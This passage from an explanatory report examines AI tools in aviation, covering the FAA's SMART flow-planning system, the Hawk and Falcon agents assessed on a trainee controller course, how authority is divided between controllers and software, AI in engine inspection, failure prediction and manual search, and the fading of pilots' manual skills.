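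The contract also covers a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will replace the decades-old software at the command centre. The new system balances traffic against capacity and supplies the data that SMART uses. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) explains that this information is currently spread across separate systems, so staff often have to work from many screens and spreadsheets. Putting it in one place could help planners even if the AI adds little.

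SMART began operating on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. On 10 November, the FAA announced it was extending the system to all 22 of its en route centres. By then, according to the agency, 180 flights had taken different routes with SMART's help. On average, each had saved 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel.

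That comes to 30 hours of flying time in 50 days, from fewer than four flights a day. The result is encouraging, but it covers only delay and fuel, not controllers' workload or recommendations that made things worse. Fifty days is also well short of the 90-day evaluation the FAA had planned for the first stage. *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the secretary as promising "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI, eight weeks before the national expansion.

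### Support and criticism

The government presents SMART as a way to reduce delays without affecting aircraft separation. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford says air traffic staff knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts every day, and that resolving them before departure would ease controllers' workload. The trade association Airlines for America welcomed the contract, but some of its members may have been less comfortable by September, since Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), citing Politico, reported that airlines still could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out.

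Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, supports SMART as a tool for planning ahead and insists that people will keep separating aircraft. He also backs the FAA's wider modernisation programme. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes him as saying that technology that handles more routine work frees controllers for more critical work. This is a reasonable hope for scheduling but more doubtful for separation, where routine decisions are part of how controllers keep track of the traffic.

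Members of Congress have focused on testing and accountability. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). On 9 October, however, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the system. They wanted to see the safety evaluations, including how SMART would perform during severe weather and equipment outages (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). They also asked how the FAA trained controllers, what standards SMART had to meet before a wider rollout, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. The November announcement did not answer their questions about testing and training.

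Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports that other critics think SMART will not solve bigger problems with air traffic control. One of these is a shortage of controllers, which Bedford acknowledges. The critics may be right about priorities, but this is a reason to hire people as well as buy software, and the FAA says it plans to hire thousands.

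### How a planning error becomes a controller's problem

*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant in the project as saying that it was not focused on "safety critical functions". SMART never tells an aircraft to turn or climb, so the statement is true in that sense. But SMART can still affect safety because it influences how many aircraft a controller has to handle, and a controller with too many is more likely to miss something.

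Suppose 45 aircraft an hour normally cross a sector, and each takes 12 minutes. The controller then has about nine on the screen at any time (45 × 12 ÷ 60). The planning software predicts that a storm will block the sector to the north, so it recommends sending another 15 flights an hour through this one. Everyone approves, and the controller now has 12 aircraft, which is busy but manageable.

The storm then drifts south. Pilots ask to fly around it, and each aircraft spends 18 minutes in the sector instead of 12. The controller has 18 aircraft, twice the normal number.

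Radio time may run out before the controller's attention does. If each flight normally needs 40 seconds of conversation, 60 flights an hour take up 40 minutes. If the storm adds 30 seconds to each, they need 70 minutes of radio time every hour. The original 45 flights would have needed about 53 minutes in the same storm. The storm would have made the sector difficult with or without SMART, but the plan removed the margin that would have kept it workable.

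Supervisors can recover by holding aircraft back in neighbouring sectors, stopping departures, or splitting the airspace between more controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how airspace is split at the London en route centre, where staff combine 32 basic sectors into 5 to 15 larger groups, depending on demand. One tactical controller normally issues the clearances in each group, often with help from a planning controller.

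Splitting a group requires a spare controller, and an understaffed facility may not have one. The same bad forecast could also overload several sectors at once, leaving their neighbours no room for the extra traffic. A human planner can misjudge a storm too, but software that coordinates the whole country could spread a single mistake further.

The risk will also depend on how the FAA uses the capacity that SMART finds. Its fact sheet promises room for new airlines, cargo operators and new types of aircraft such as air taxis. If additional flights use all of that capacity, controllers will have less slack when a forecast is wrong. The FAA could check for this by comparing the predicted and actual number of aircraft in each sector, especially on the days with the largest errors, which an average saving per flight would hide.

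### How Alaska Airlines' dispatchers came to accept a similar tool

Airline dispatchers have used comparable software for longer. A dispatcher plans a flight's route and fuel and follows its progress from the ground. Alaska Airlines began using Flyways, also made by Air Space Intelligence, in 2021. The software combines information on traffic, wind and weather, predicts how conditions will change during the flight, and suggests routes. The dispatcher can try alternatives before choosing one.

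In Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, says it took a while to convince sceptical dispatchers that Flyways was a decision-making aid and would not "run rogue". They accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, says one of the hardest things was that many users had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from static displays and now had to work from a prediction.

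This is a plausible account of how people come to trust a tool. Dispatchers could compare a suggested route with their own and soon find out whether the flight had saved time. They also still decided which route to use. However, the account comes from a manager and a vendor, and it describes only acceptance. Nobody has reported how often dispatchers reject a poor suggestion, or whether they do so less often now than in 2021.

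The savings are also hard to assess. Alaska says Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. Even if the total were only 20,000 hours, that would be 50 gallons an hour, roughly a tenth of the rate implied by the FAA's figures for SMART. Alaska's hours and fuel figures may cover different periods or count different things.

Controllers could have more trouble learning to trust SMART this way. A dispatcher follows a flight from plan to arrival, while a local manager sees only the part that crosses the facility's airspace. If a recommended delay prevents congestion, the manager sees normal traffic and has no way of knowing whether it would have been congested without the delay.

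### Testing two agents on a course for new controllers

Software for separating aircraft is further from everyday use. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) states that no system in operation automates a controller's decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts, but the controller has to work out a solution.

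Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, whose agents Hawk and Falcon also appeared in the sessions where controllers criticised their displays. The researchers wanted a more realistic test than the simplified traffic puzzles common in academic work, so they chose the basic course that NATS, a project partner, gives its new trainees.

The course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, set in a fictional airspace called Medway. Instructors grade trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. "Controlling" means directing aircraft skillfully, such as with well-timed climbs and accurate headings. "Coordination" means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height and place.

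The researchers spent a year adapting this for software and held 15 workshops to decide what to include. They rebuilt the exercises in Bluebird's own simulator. To check the rebuilt versions, they replayed trainees' instructions from 46 sessions and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. The average sideways error was about a quarter of a mile or less. Fewer than 8% of aircraft in any exercise strayed beyond the limits instructors had suggested, and the researchers checked those by hand.

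Hawk uses a decision tree based on expert interviews and training materials. One set of rules deals with safety and conflicts, and another is meant to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising height. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and heights, and uses an optimiser to repeatedly adjust them in search of a safe and efficient plan. Because neither agent learns from data, the results are evidence about rules and optimisation, and a neural network might make different mistakes.

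### How reliable were the graders?

Instructors might disagree about what good controlling looks like, particularly when the controller is a computer. To test this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade the same 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Each run lasted about 30 minutes.

The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means that two instructors ranked the runs identically. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among all the instructors on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees.

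This is enough to show that the grades aren't arbitrary, but one instructor's grade could still differ from another's. Rank correlations also measure only whether people agree on which runs were better. Two instructors could rank the runs the same way and still disagree about which ones were acceptable. The course partly addresses this by requiring written reasons for each grade and having a separate assessor make the final decision.

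### What Hawk and Falcon achieved

For the assessment, each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded it on a four-point scale and wrote a report. The assessor then read the reports together and judged each area satisfactory (a pass) or unsatisfactory (a fail).

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
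| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon did well on coordination because its designers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit height. Its solutions were otherwise less like those taught on the course, because it searched for highly optimised paths and did not favour orderly, repeatable methods. Hawk's individual grades for controlling were higher than Falcon's in January, probably because experts had supplied many of Hawk's techniques.

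The written reports were specific enough for Hawk's developers to act on. In January, three aircraft did not reach their exit heights, and Hawk seemed to make short-term plans that did not account for the wider traffic. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk prioritised exit heights more, identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into useful positions in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height.

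The improvement is real, but it may overstate how well Hawk would handle unfamiliar traffic. The researchers held back the assessment exercises, as the college does with trainees. However, they appear to have used the same three exercises in both rounds, and the developers read detailed reports on the first round before the second. The three exercises also cover only 90 minutes of traffic.

A trainee needs a satisfactory result in every area to pass, so Hawk would have failed the course. The researchers also left out two of the six areas, communication and human factors. The agents sent instructions through a software connection, so they never had to speak on the radio, understand a pilot's hurried request or notice when a pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly. "Human factors" on this course includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes, which have no obvious equivalent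 in software.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

Falcon had no losses of separation in its exercises, and assessors found that Hawk had maintained separation too. Both agents still failed on safety because the course also requires what controllers call "ensuring" separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing further and events do not go as expected.

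Suppose one airliner is cruising at 34,000 feet and another, on a crossing track, needs to climb from 30,000 to 37,000 feet. They will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in three and a half minutes, and by then the climbing aircraft must be at 35,000 feet or higher.

An agent predicts that the second aircraft will climb at 1,800 feet a minute and clears it straight to 37,000 feet. If the prediction is right, the aircraft passes 35,000 feet about 40 seconds before it comes within 5 miles of the first. If it is heavily loaded and climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will be at 34,200 feet when the two come within 5 miles, 200 feet above the first aircraft.

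A careful controller would clear the climbing aircraft to 33,000 feet first, and let it continue once the two aircraft had passed each other. A slow climb, a late response or a failed radio could not then bring them together. The climbing aircraft would spend a few minutes at a less efficient height. The controller could also turn one aircraft behind the other before allowing the climb.

If the climb goes as predicted, both methods produce a flight with no loss of separation, so a developer who counts only such losses would score them equally. This is a good reason to include instructors in the test. In their comments on Hawk, the assessors recorded six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, although no aircraft came too close.

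The difference also affects anyone supervising the software. With the direct climb, a controller has to notice that the aircraft is climbing slowly and stop it at 33,000 feet, which it will reach after two and a half minutes. The stepped climb does not need this monitoring. An agent that only keeps aircraft apart therefore depends on close human attention, which people find hard to maintain when failures are rare. Carvell and colleagues did not test this, since the instructors were there to grade the agents and no controller had to step in.

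### Approval, veto and delegation

Designers can divide authority between a controller and an AI-based system in several ways. The most cautious is approval, in which the system proposes a clearance and waits for the controller's response. If the controller is too busy to respond, the aircraft keeps its current clearance. This is safe as long as the proposal comes early and the current clearance is safe. Approval takes time. The MAHALO trials showed that controllers' willingness to accept a proposal can depend on how closely it resembles their own solution.

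Under a veto arrangement, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the controller stops it. The runway-sequencing assistant for Alicante works this way. The controller saves a click for every acceptable proposal, but silence may mean either that the controller agrees or that the controller never saw the message.

In the sector with 60 flights an hour, routine radio calls took up 40 minutes of every hour, so two out of three proposals would appear while the controller was in a conversation. A 20-second limit might then leave ten seconds to read the proposal, understand it and object. Remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras, raise a similar difficulty if one person looks after several airports, because the time to object to a proposal at one can run out while the controller is watching a landing at another. A veto is much better suited to actions that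 are easy to reverse, such as a change in a queue that is still 15 minutes long, than to a clearance to climb through another aircraft's height.

Delegation goes further, because the controller hands over a whole flight or task, which the system manages until one of them ends the arrangement. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and part of Germany, is developing a system called ARGOS that would take over simple flights so that controllers can concentrate on the others. Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions, but describe it as a prototype that is not yet in operation. It relies on hand-designed problem-solving rules, known as heuristics.

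| Arrangement | If the controller does nothing | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The aircraft keeps its current clearance | The controller accepts proposals out of habit, or too late | MAHALO's conflict advice (simulator trials) |
| Veto | The system acts | A bad action goes ahead unseen | Alicante's runway-sequencing assistant (prototype) |
| Delegation | The system keeps managing the flight | The controller loses track of the flight and gets it back at a bad moment | ARGOS (prototype) |

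### Which flights to delegate, and when to hand them back

A simple flight is hard to define because its simplicity depends on the traffic around it. Suppose a controller has 12 aircraft and delegates six to software. Of the 66 possible pairs of aircraft, the software is responsible for both aircraft in 15 and the controller for both in another 15. In the remaining 36, each is responsible for one.

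Most of those 36 pairs will never come near each other, but somebody has to be responsible for each one that might. If the software turns a delegated aircraft left just as the controller turns another right, the two turns can create a conflict even though each was sensible on its own. The software therefore needs information about the controller's plans, many of which exist only in the controller's head. Delegating all the traffic in a separate altitude band would avoid much of this problem, but few sectors have traffic that divides neatly by altitude. Another option is to delegate tasks instead of flights, as CODA does.

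The timing of a handover matters just as much. If two aircraft are flying directly towards each other at the same height, each covering 8 miles a minute, a 15-degree turn by one of them will keep them 5 miles apart only if it begins when they are at least about 38 miles apart, or 2.4 minutes before they would meet. If the controller needs a minute to understand the situation and another 30 seconds to give the instruction, hear the pilot repeat it and see the aircraft start to turn, the software has to return the flight almost four minutes before the aircraft would meet.

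With three minutes' notice, the controller would have to use a sharper turn. A 30-degree turn works if it starts 1.2 minutes before the aircraft would meet, which requires 2.7 minutes' notice in total. With two minutes' notice, even that turn would come too late, and the controller would have to change one aircraft's altitude quickly or turn both aircraft. These figures assume the controller is free to respond at once.

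That assumption is optimistic, because software is most likely to hand flights back when traffic becomes complicated, which is also when the controller is busiest. A storm could make several delegated flights unsuitable for automation at the same moment. Returning them to the controller early would help, but a system that returned flights too readily would create the workload it was meant to remove.

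Ensured separation would make late handovers less dangerous. If every delegated aircraft already has a clearance that keeps it safe without further instructions, the controller who takes it back has time to work out a better plan. Systems that share control would therefore benefit most from being able to ensure separation, which Hawk and Falcon both failed to do.

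## What happens when AI assists maintenance staff?

AI can examine pictures of damage, forecast which parts will fail and find a page in a manual much faster than maintenance staff can. It is less clear whether AI helps staff miss fewer faults. In a 2022 comparison, people did better than two kinds of software at inspecting engine blades. The later results described here are mostly about time saved or better measurement.

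### Hidden errors and signatures

Pilots and controllers usually learn about a mistake within minutes. A technician who overlooks a small crack may never find out, because the aircraft can fly for months before the crack matters. Designers plan for missed cracks. EASA's 2024 guidance explains that many inspections are meant to find damage before it grows to a critical size, so a crack missed at one inspection can still be found at the next. This protection is weaker if the next inspection misses the crack for the same reason.

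Maintenance work also passes between shifts. If the night shift photographs a wing and the day shift repairs it, a technician who reads "no damage found" needs to know which areas the software covered and whether a person looked at them too.

After maintenance, a licensed person signs to release the aircraft. In the UK, whose rules derive from the European ones, the Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* requires verification that the organisation has properly done all the work ordered and that there are no "known" problems that endanger flight safety. An engineer can therefore properly release an aircraft with a crack that nobody found. The signature makes someone answerable for the work, but it adds no protection unless the inspection was good.

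EASA expects Level 1 systems to fit the current rules, because a person still closes each task. At Level 2, people would have to sign for work that a system had done. At Level 3, people would no longer declare each aircraft fit to fly. Instead, systems would withdraw aircraft they found unfit.

### Inspecting engine blades

Inspectors first look inside an assembled engine with a borescope, a thin camera on a flexible tube. If they find serious damage, the engine is disassembled so they can examine each blade. Software can mark suspect areas in the images, but an inspector still has to decide whether each marked area is damaged, measure any damage, compare it with the manufacturer's limits and record the result for whoever signs the release.

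*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (Aust and Pons, 2022) compared 50 staff from an engine maintenance company with three technologies, only one of which had learned from data. Eighteen of the staff inspected parts every day, and the others were engineers and assembly workers with some inspection experience.

| Task | Technology | Accuracy: people | Accuracy: technology | Time per blade: people | Time per blade: technology |
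|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of removed blades | Hand-written image-processing rules | 76.2% | 48.8% | 15 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Borescope images | Deep learning | 63.8% | 47.4% | 21 seconds | 0.025 seconds |
| Blades held in the hand | 3D scanner | 84.0% | 100% | 22 seconds | 55 seconds |

The rule-based program looked for damage along the edges of blades, so it often missed dents on their surfaces. The learning-based program, a commercial prototype, missed every bent blade and had trouble with poor lighting. It also marked harmless deposits as damage and missed real damage that looked similar. It might have done better with video, which shows each blade from several angles. The scanner got its perfect score in a test without dirty blades, a common cause of false alarms, and its time of 55 seconds doesn't include setup.

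Image recognition has improved much since 2022, so the 47.4% figure is out of date. The results for people probably still hold. When they saw the same blade twice, they gave the same verdict 82.5% of the time. They agreed with one another only 15.4% of the time, which presumably means that all of them agreed on about one blade in seven.

All three technologies gave the same answer every time. That consistency is useful for tracking wear, but running the same picture through the program again will never reveal a missed defect, though a second inspector might notice it. In *AMC 145.A.48(c) Performance of maintenance*, guidance in force until July 2024, the UK CAA asked organisations to reduce the chance of someone repeating an error in identical tasks and so compromising more than one system. A model that inspects both engines of an aircraft could repeat an error on both, just as a tired inspector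 could.

### What has changed since 2022

Engine manufacturers now promote AI inspection. Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method* describes algorithms that analyse images of turbine blades "with exceptional precision" and find even the smallest wear. This is the company's description of its own product, and an airline would want to know how many and what kind of damaged blades the algorithms miss.

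The evidence on measuring defects is better. *Enhancing Aircraft Engine Part Inspection Using a Handheld 3D Scanner* (Aust and Donskoy, 2025) reports a test in which five technicians measured 15 known defects, three times each, with a handheld scanner and with the older method of making a silicone copy and projecting its outline. Variation due to the measuring process was 39.9% with the older method and 8.5% with the scanner, and the novice improved most. For defects of 0.0005 inches, an accurate measurement was about three times as likely with the scanner.

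The scanner is not an AI system, both researchers work for the engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney, and the technicians already knew where the defects were. But the result matters for AI inspection because measuring a correctly marked dent badly can still lead to a wrong decision.

*A Blockchain-based Traceability System for AI-Driven Engine Blade Inspection* (March 2026) describes prototype software that records the name and version of the AI model used in each inspection, the defects the model detected, and its confidence in them. If a later version turns out to miss a type of crack, a maintenance organisation could find every blade that version had passed. The prototype's detector was trained on synthetic images, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would inspect dirty blades in a real engine.

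### Why people miss rare defects

In laboratory searches, people miss a target more often when few of the pictures contain one, partly because they learn from experience when to stop looking. After checking hundreds of blades without finding a defect, an inspector spends a little less time on each new one.

Inspectors also miss a larger share of damage when it is rare because they want more evidence before calling something a defect. Suppose an inspector's impressions of sound and damaged blades follow two bell curves whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart. If half the blades are damaged, the inspector makes the fewest mistakes by drawing the line halfway between the curves, which misses 11% of the damage. If only one blade in 100 is damaged, most doubtful marks are harmless, and the line that gives the fewest mistakes misses 72%. Real inspectors should not accept nearly that many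 misses, because missing a crack is much worse than measuring a harmless scratch. But nearly every scratch they measure turns out to be harmless, and that experience pushes them to want more evidence.

People who frequently see damage stay alert to it, so results look better in inspection trials than in ordinary work. Aust and Pons's figures for the rule-based program imply that nearly four in five of the photographs of removed blades showed damage, so the 76.2% figure may be too high for a hangar where damage is rare.

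### Do AI marks draw attention away from the rest?

AI marks could help inspectors find rare defects by giving them a reason to look again. The marks could also encourage automation bias. EASA's guidance warns that inspectors may check less thoroughly when a system they trust shows no defect. Aust and Pons tested people and software separately, so their study cannot show which effect is larger.

Software that marks defects can reduce the number found if it leads inspectors to search less carefully elsewhere. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 75 of 100 defects, the software marks 40, and the two miss defects independently. If the inspector confirms every correct mark and searches the rest as carefully as before, together they find 85 (40 plus three-quarters of the other 60). If the inspector looks only at the marks, they find 40. Together they find fewer defects than the inspector would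 alone if the inspector finds less than about 58% of the unmarked ones.

Software that marks 90 of the 100 defects would be an improvement even if the inspector checked only what it marked, but the ten it missed would then stay on the aircraft. Assuming that the inspector and the software miss defects independently is also optimistic, because both the people and the software in the 2022 study had trouble with dents.

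A sensible precaution is to have inspectors record their own findings before they see the marks. Several pilots in the Hamburg experiment similarly wanted to decide before seeing a recommendation. The organisation could also mix in pictures of known damage, which would make defects less rare and let it count how many of these inspectors miss. None of the inspection studies described here tested either idea.

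### Predicting failures

EASA's guidance works through a possible system for predicting corrosion. Airlines currently inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they adjust for the whole fleet based on what they find. A machine-learning model could estimate the risk in each area of each aircraft, using data on rainfall, temperature, de-icing fluid, pollution and cargo such as seafood. A planner would use the estimate to schedule an inspection, and a technician would inspect the area. An engineer would sign for that work, but nobody would sign for the forecast.

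An airline could use a model's corrosion forecast to bring an inspection forward or put it back. Wrongly bringing one forward wastes time and money, while wrongly putting one back leaves corrosion to grow undetected. An airline that wants to learn how good the model is could start by using it only to add inspections, keeping the fixed intervals as the maximum time between inspections.

Aviation Week's *Boeing Launches AI-Powered Data Platform For Digital Services* reports that in October 2026 Boeing launched Dataliner, a platform that connects fragmented data to support fleet maintenance. The Pioneer's *GE Aerospace taps AI to cut engine maintenance turnaround time* (2026) quotes an executive who credits AI forecasting with cutting the time for engine work by around five days. That is a large saving, but it does not measure how many alerts were wrong or how many failures came without an alert,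 and there is little public field evidence on either.

### An alert to remove a valve

Suppose an airliner lands at ten in the evening and leaves at six the next morning. A machine-learning model predicts that a valve controlling hot air from the left engine will fail within 50 flights, and recommends removing it that night. The valve still works, and the airport has no spare.

When an AI system warns that a valve is likely to fail within 50 flights, the engineer first needs to know what the warning is based on. If the valve has opened more slowly every week, that is a better reason to remove it than one odd reading, which could come from a faulty sensor. A test on the ground may show whether the valve is faulty. The engineer also needs to know what would happen if the valve failed in flight, and whether the aircraft's approved limits allow it to fly with the valve out of use. At six flights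 a day, 50 flights take about eight days, so waiting three days for a spare looks reasonable unless the valve could easily fail in the first few days.

British rules limit the engineer's freedom to wait. The maintenance organisation must report new defects and unfinished work to whoever is responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy. If it cannot finish all the ordered work, it may release the aircraft only within the aircraft's approved limitations, and must record this on the certificate. The CAA's *AMC1 145.A.50(e) Certification of maintenance* adds that a maintenance organisation in doubt about a decision to defer should tell the regulator before issuing the certificate. If the ground test reveals something that endangers flight safety, such as the significant cracking or fuel leakage listed in the CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance*, the ordinary reasons for waiting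 no longer apply.

These rules are hard to apply to a prediction because nothing has failed yet. An airline should decide in advance whether an alert counts as a defect, ordered work or only advice, so that an engineer on a night shift does not have to.

The value of an AI model's alerts depends on how often they are correct. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 valves are about to fail. The model catches eight of them and raises false alarms for 2% of the healthy valves, or about 20. Eight of the 28 alerts are therefore correct, or about 29%.

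If each needless removal costs £5,000 in labour, parts and testing, the 20 false alarms cost £100,000. If each failure away from base costs an extra £40,000, the eight correct alerts save £320,000, so the airline should act on the alerts. For a part whose failure costs only an extra £10,000, acting on the same model's alerts would lose money. Every needless removal also disturbs a working system, and the technician may make a mistake when putting it back together.

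The absence of an alert is also informative. Of the 972 valves without an alert, two are about to fail, so the risk falls from one in 100 to about one in 490. That figure holds only if the data arrived and the valve fails in a way that the model's sensors can detect. Staff would also see no alert if the data link were broken. EASA notes that a system could send either warnings or regular status reports. A weekly report has the advantage that people notice when it doesn't arrive.

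Airlines may also find it hard to learn from their alerts. Once a technician removes a valve because of an alert, the valve can no longer fail in flight, so the airline can't tell a correct prediction from a false alarm until a workshop tests the part.

### Searching the manual

Maintenance staff spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information, according to research cited in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Work on one electrical connector in an Airbus A320's anti-skid system involved 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Some technicians therefore start without reading everything. A language model that finds the right page could make them more likely to read it. Documentation is among the first uses of Airbus's 2026 agreement with the French company Mistral AI, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation,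 Pilot Assistance*.

Ha and colleagues built a system that answers technicians' questions from the 961-page manual of the Cessna 172, a small training aircraft. One model compares the question with an image of every page and picks the five closest matches. GPT-4.1, a general model that can read images, then writes an answer from those pages. The researchers tested the search with 400 questions written by another language model and checked by maintenance specialists.

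| Type of question | Correct page ranked first | Correct page in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% |

The AI took about 17 seconds to find the pages and write an answer. The researchers did not time any technicians for comparison, but leafing through a manual seems likely to take much longer.

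In one failure, the system was asked how to remove a radio antenna, and its search found a drawing of the antenna but not the page of instructions next to it. GPT-4.1 wrote plausible steps from the drawing. They left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch, and had the technician disconnect the cable before removing the screws. In the manual, the screws come out first, and pulling the antenna away disconnects the cable. A newer model might detect that the instructions are missing, but a technician who has never done the job probably would not.

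The test's main score for written answers would not reliably expose such a mistake, because it measures how similar an answer's wording and meaning are to the manual's. An answer that gave exactly the right tightening range for a pipe fitting scored 86.6%, below the average of 87.2%. A useful score would count missing steps, wrong numbers and steps in the wrong order.

It is safer to use such a system as an index to the approved pages. The technician opens the right page, works from it and signs for having followed it. If the system drafts the steps instead, the technician has less to read but no longer sees the approved page's instruction to turn off the power.

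### Tools that people check and tools they rely on

In September 2026, EASA said that a tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is good enough for its job, if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should have qualification that matches the risk. This distinction applies to all the uses above. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

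The same software can fall on either side of the line, depending on how people use it.

| Use | People check the output | People rely on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Blade images | The inspector searches every image, marked or not | The inspector looks only at the marks |
| Failure prediction | Staff test the part and keep the normal inspection dates | Staff delay an inspection because there is no alert |
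| Manual search | The technician works from the approved page | The technician follows the drafted steps |

This distinction is sensible, but a tool can move from one category to the other as inspectors' habits change, even if the software stays the same. An inspector might search every image in the first month but only the marked ones by the sixth, while the paperwork would still describe the tool as fully checked.

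### Does a hurried check count as independent?

EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities does not define how long or how thorough a check must be. Maintenance already has a stricter standard of independence, though it applies to people checking other people's work. Under the CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, an independent inspection needs a second qualified person, trained and experienced in that inspection, who did not do or supervise the work. On flight controls, for example, this person checks the disturbed parts, moves the system through its full range and confirms that it moves the right way. The work card identifies both people.

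A person may reinspect their own work only in unforeseen circumstances, when nobody else is available. Failing to put a second qualified person on the shift does not count as unforeseen.

By that standard, a technician who glances at the software's marks and presses "accept" has not made an independent check. The check is incomplete because it skips the unmarked areas, and it is hardly independent because the technician has seen the software's answer first. Both problems remain even if a different person signs the work card.

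People in the 2022 study needed 15 seconds to check each picture, and they were still wrong about nearly a quarter of them. At that speed, checking one picture of each of 1,000 blades takes a little over four hours. If a manager allows only one hour because software has already screened the pictures, each blade gets 3.6 seconds. A maintenance organisation would need good evidence to save those three hours and still call the output fully checked.

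## What training do operators need, and which skills fade?

Operators who work with AI need to be able to do the task without it, know where it is likely to go wrong, and have practised rejecting its output. Mental skills seem most at risk of fading, such as keeping track of an aircraft's position or working out which instrument is faulty. Airline pilots who had used conventional automation for most of their careers could still fly well by hand, but many struggled with the thinking that manual flying requires. Direct evidence about skill loss from AI is mixed and comes mainly from outside aviation.

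### Three kinds of training

For a controller whose software proposes turns to resolve conflicts, training in the unaided task means finding and resolving conflicts from the radar picture alone. Training in the system's limits covers what data it uses and what information it lacks, such as a pilot's request to avoid a storm. Practice in rejecting its output means being given bad proposals in a simulator and finding a better solution in time while handling other traffic.

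Controlling traffic manually, knowing the software's limits and rejecting its bad advice are separate skills, and a person can be good at one and bad at another. A controller with 20 years of manual experience may know nothing about the software's blind spots. A new controller may be able to list every limitation and still accept a bad turn while three pilots are calling. A classroom course can teach the limits fairly cheaply, but controllers probably have to practise rejecting advice under time pressure.

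Operators who have lost a skill may need different training from those who never learned it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines de-skilling as the decline, through disuse, of a skill that someone once had. Renewed practice may be enough to restore that skill, but someone who has relied on an aid since the first day of training may need to be taught it from the beginning.

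### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of its conventional automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

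The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They rarely strayed from their course, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more trouble controlling speed, especially after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they were more than 10 knots off on 12 of 32 speed assignments.

Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do early in their training. Only one flew the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three went below the minimum height, and six did not fly the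 published heading afterwards.

The researchers then disabled the warnings that identify faulty instruments and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot said something was wrong, but fewer investigated. When an altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 pilots checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 ended up more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Another fault made all the airspeed readings wrong, much like the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the Air France pilot, but only five added thrust.

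Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation is doing, but it could also be that weaker pilots are more easily distracted. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study cannot measure how much skill each had lost. Its results match a 1971 study cited by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who stopped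 flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills much better than their mental ones.

### Evidence from outside aviation

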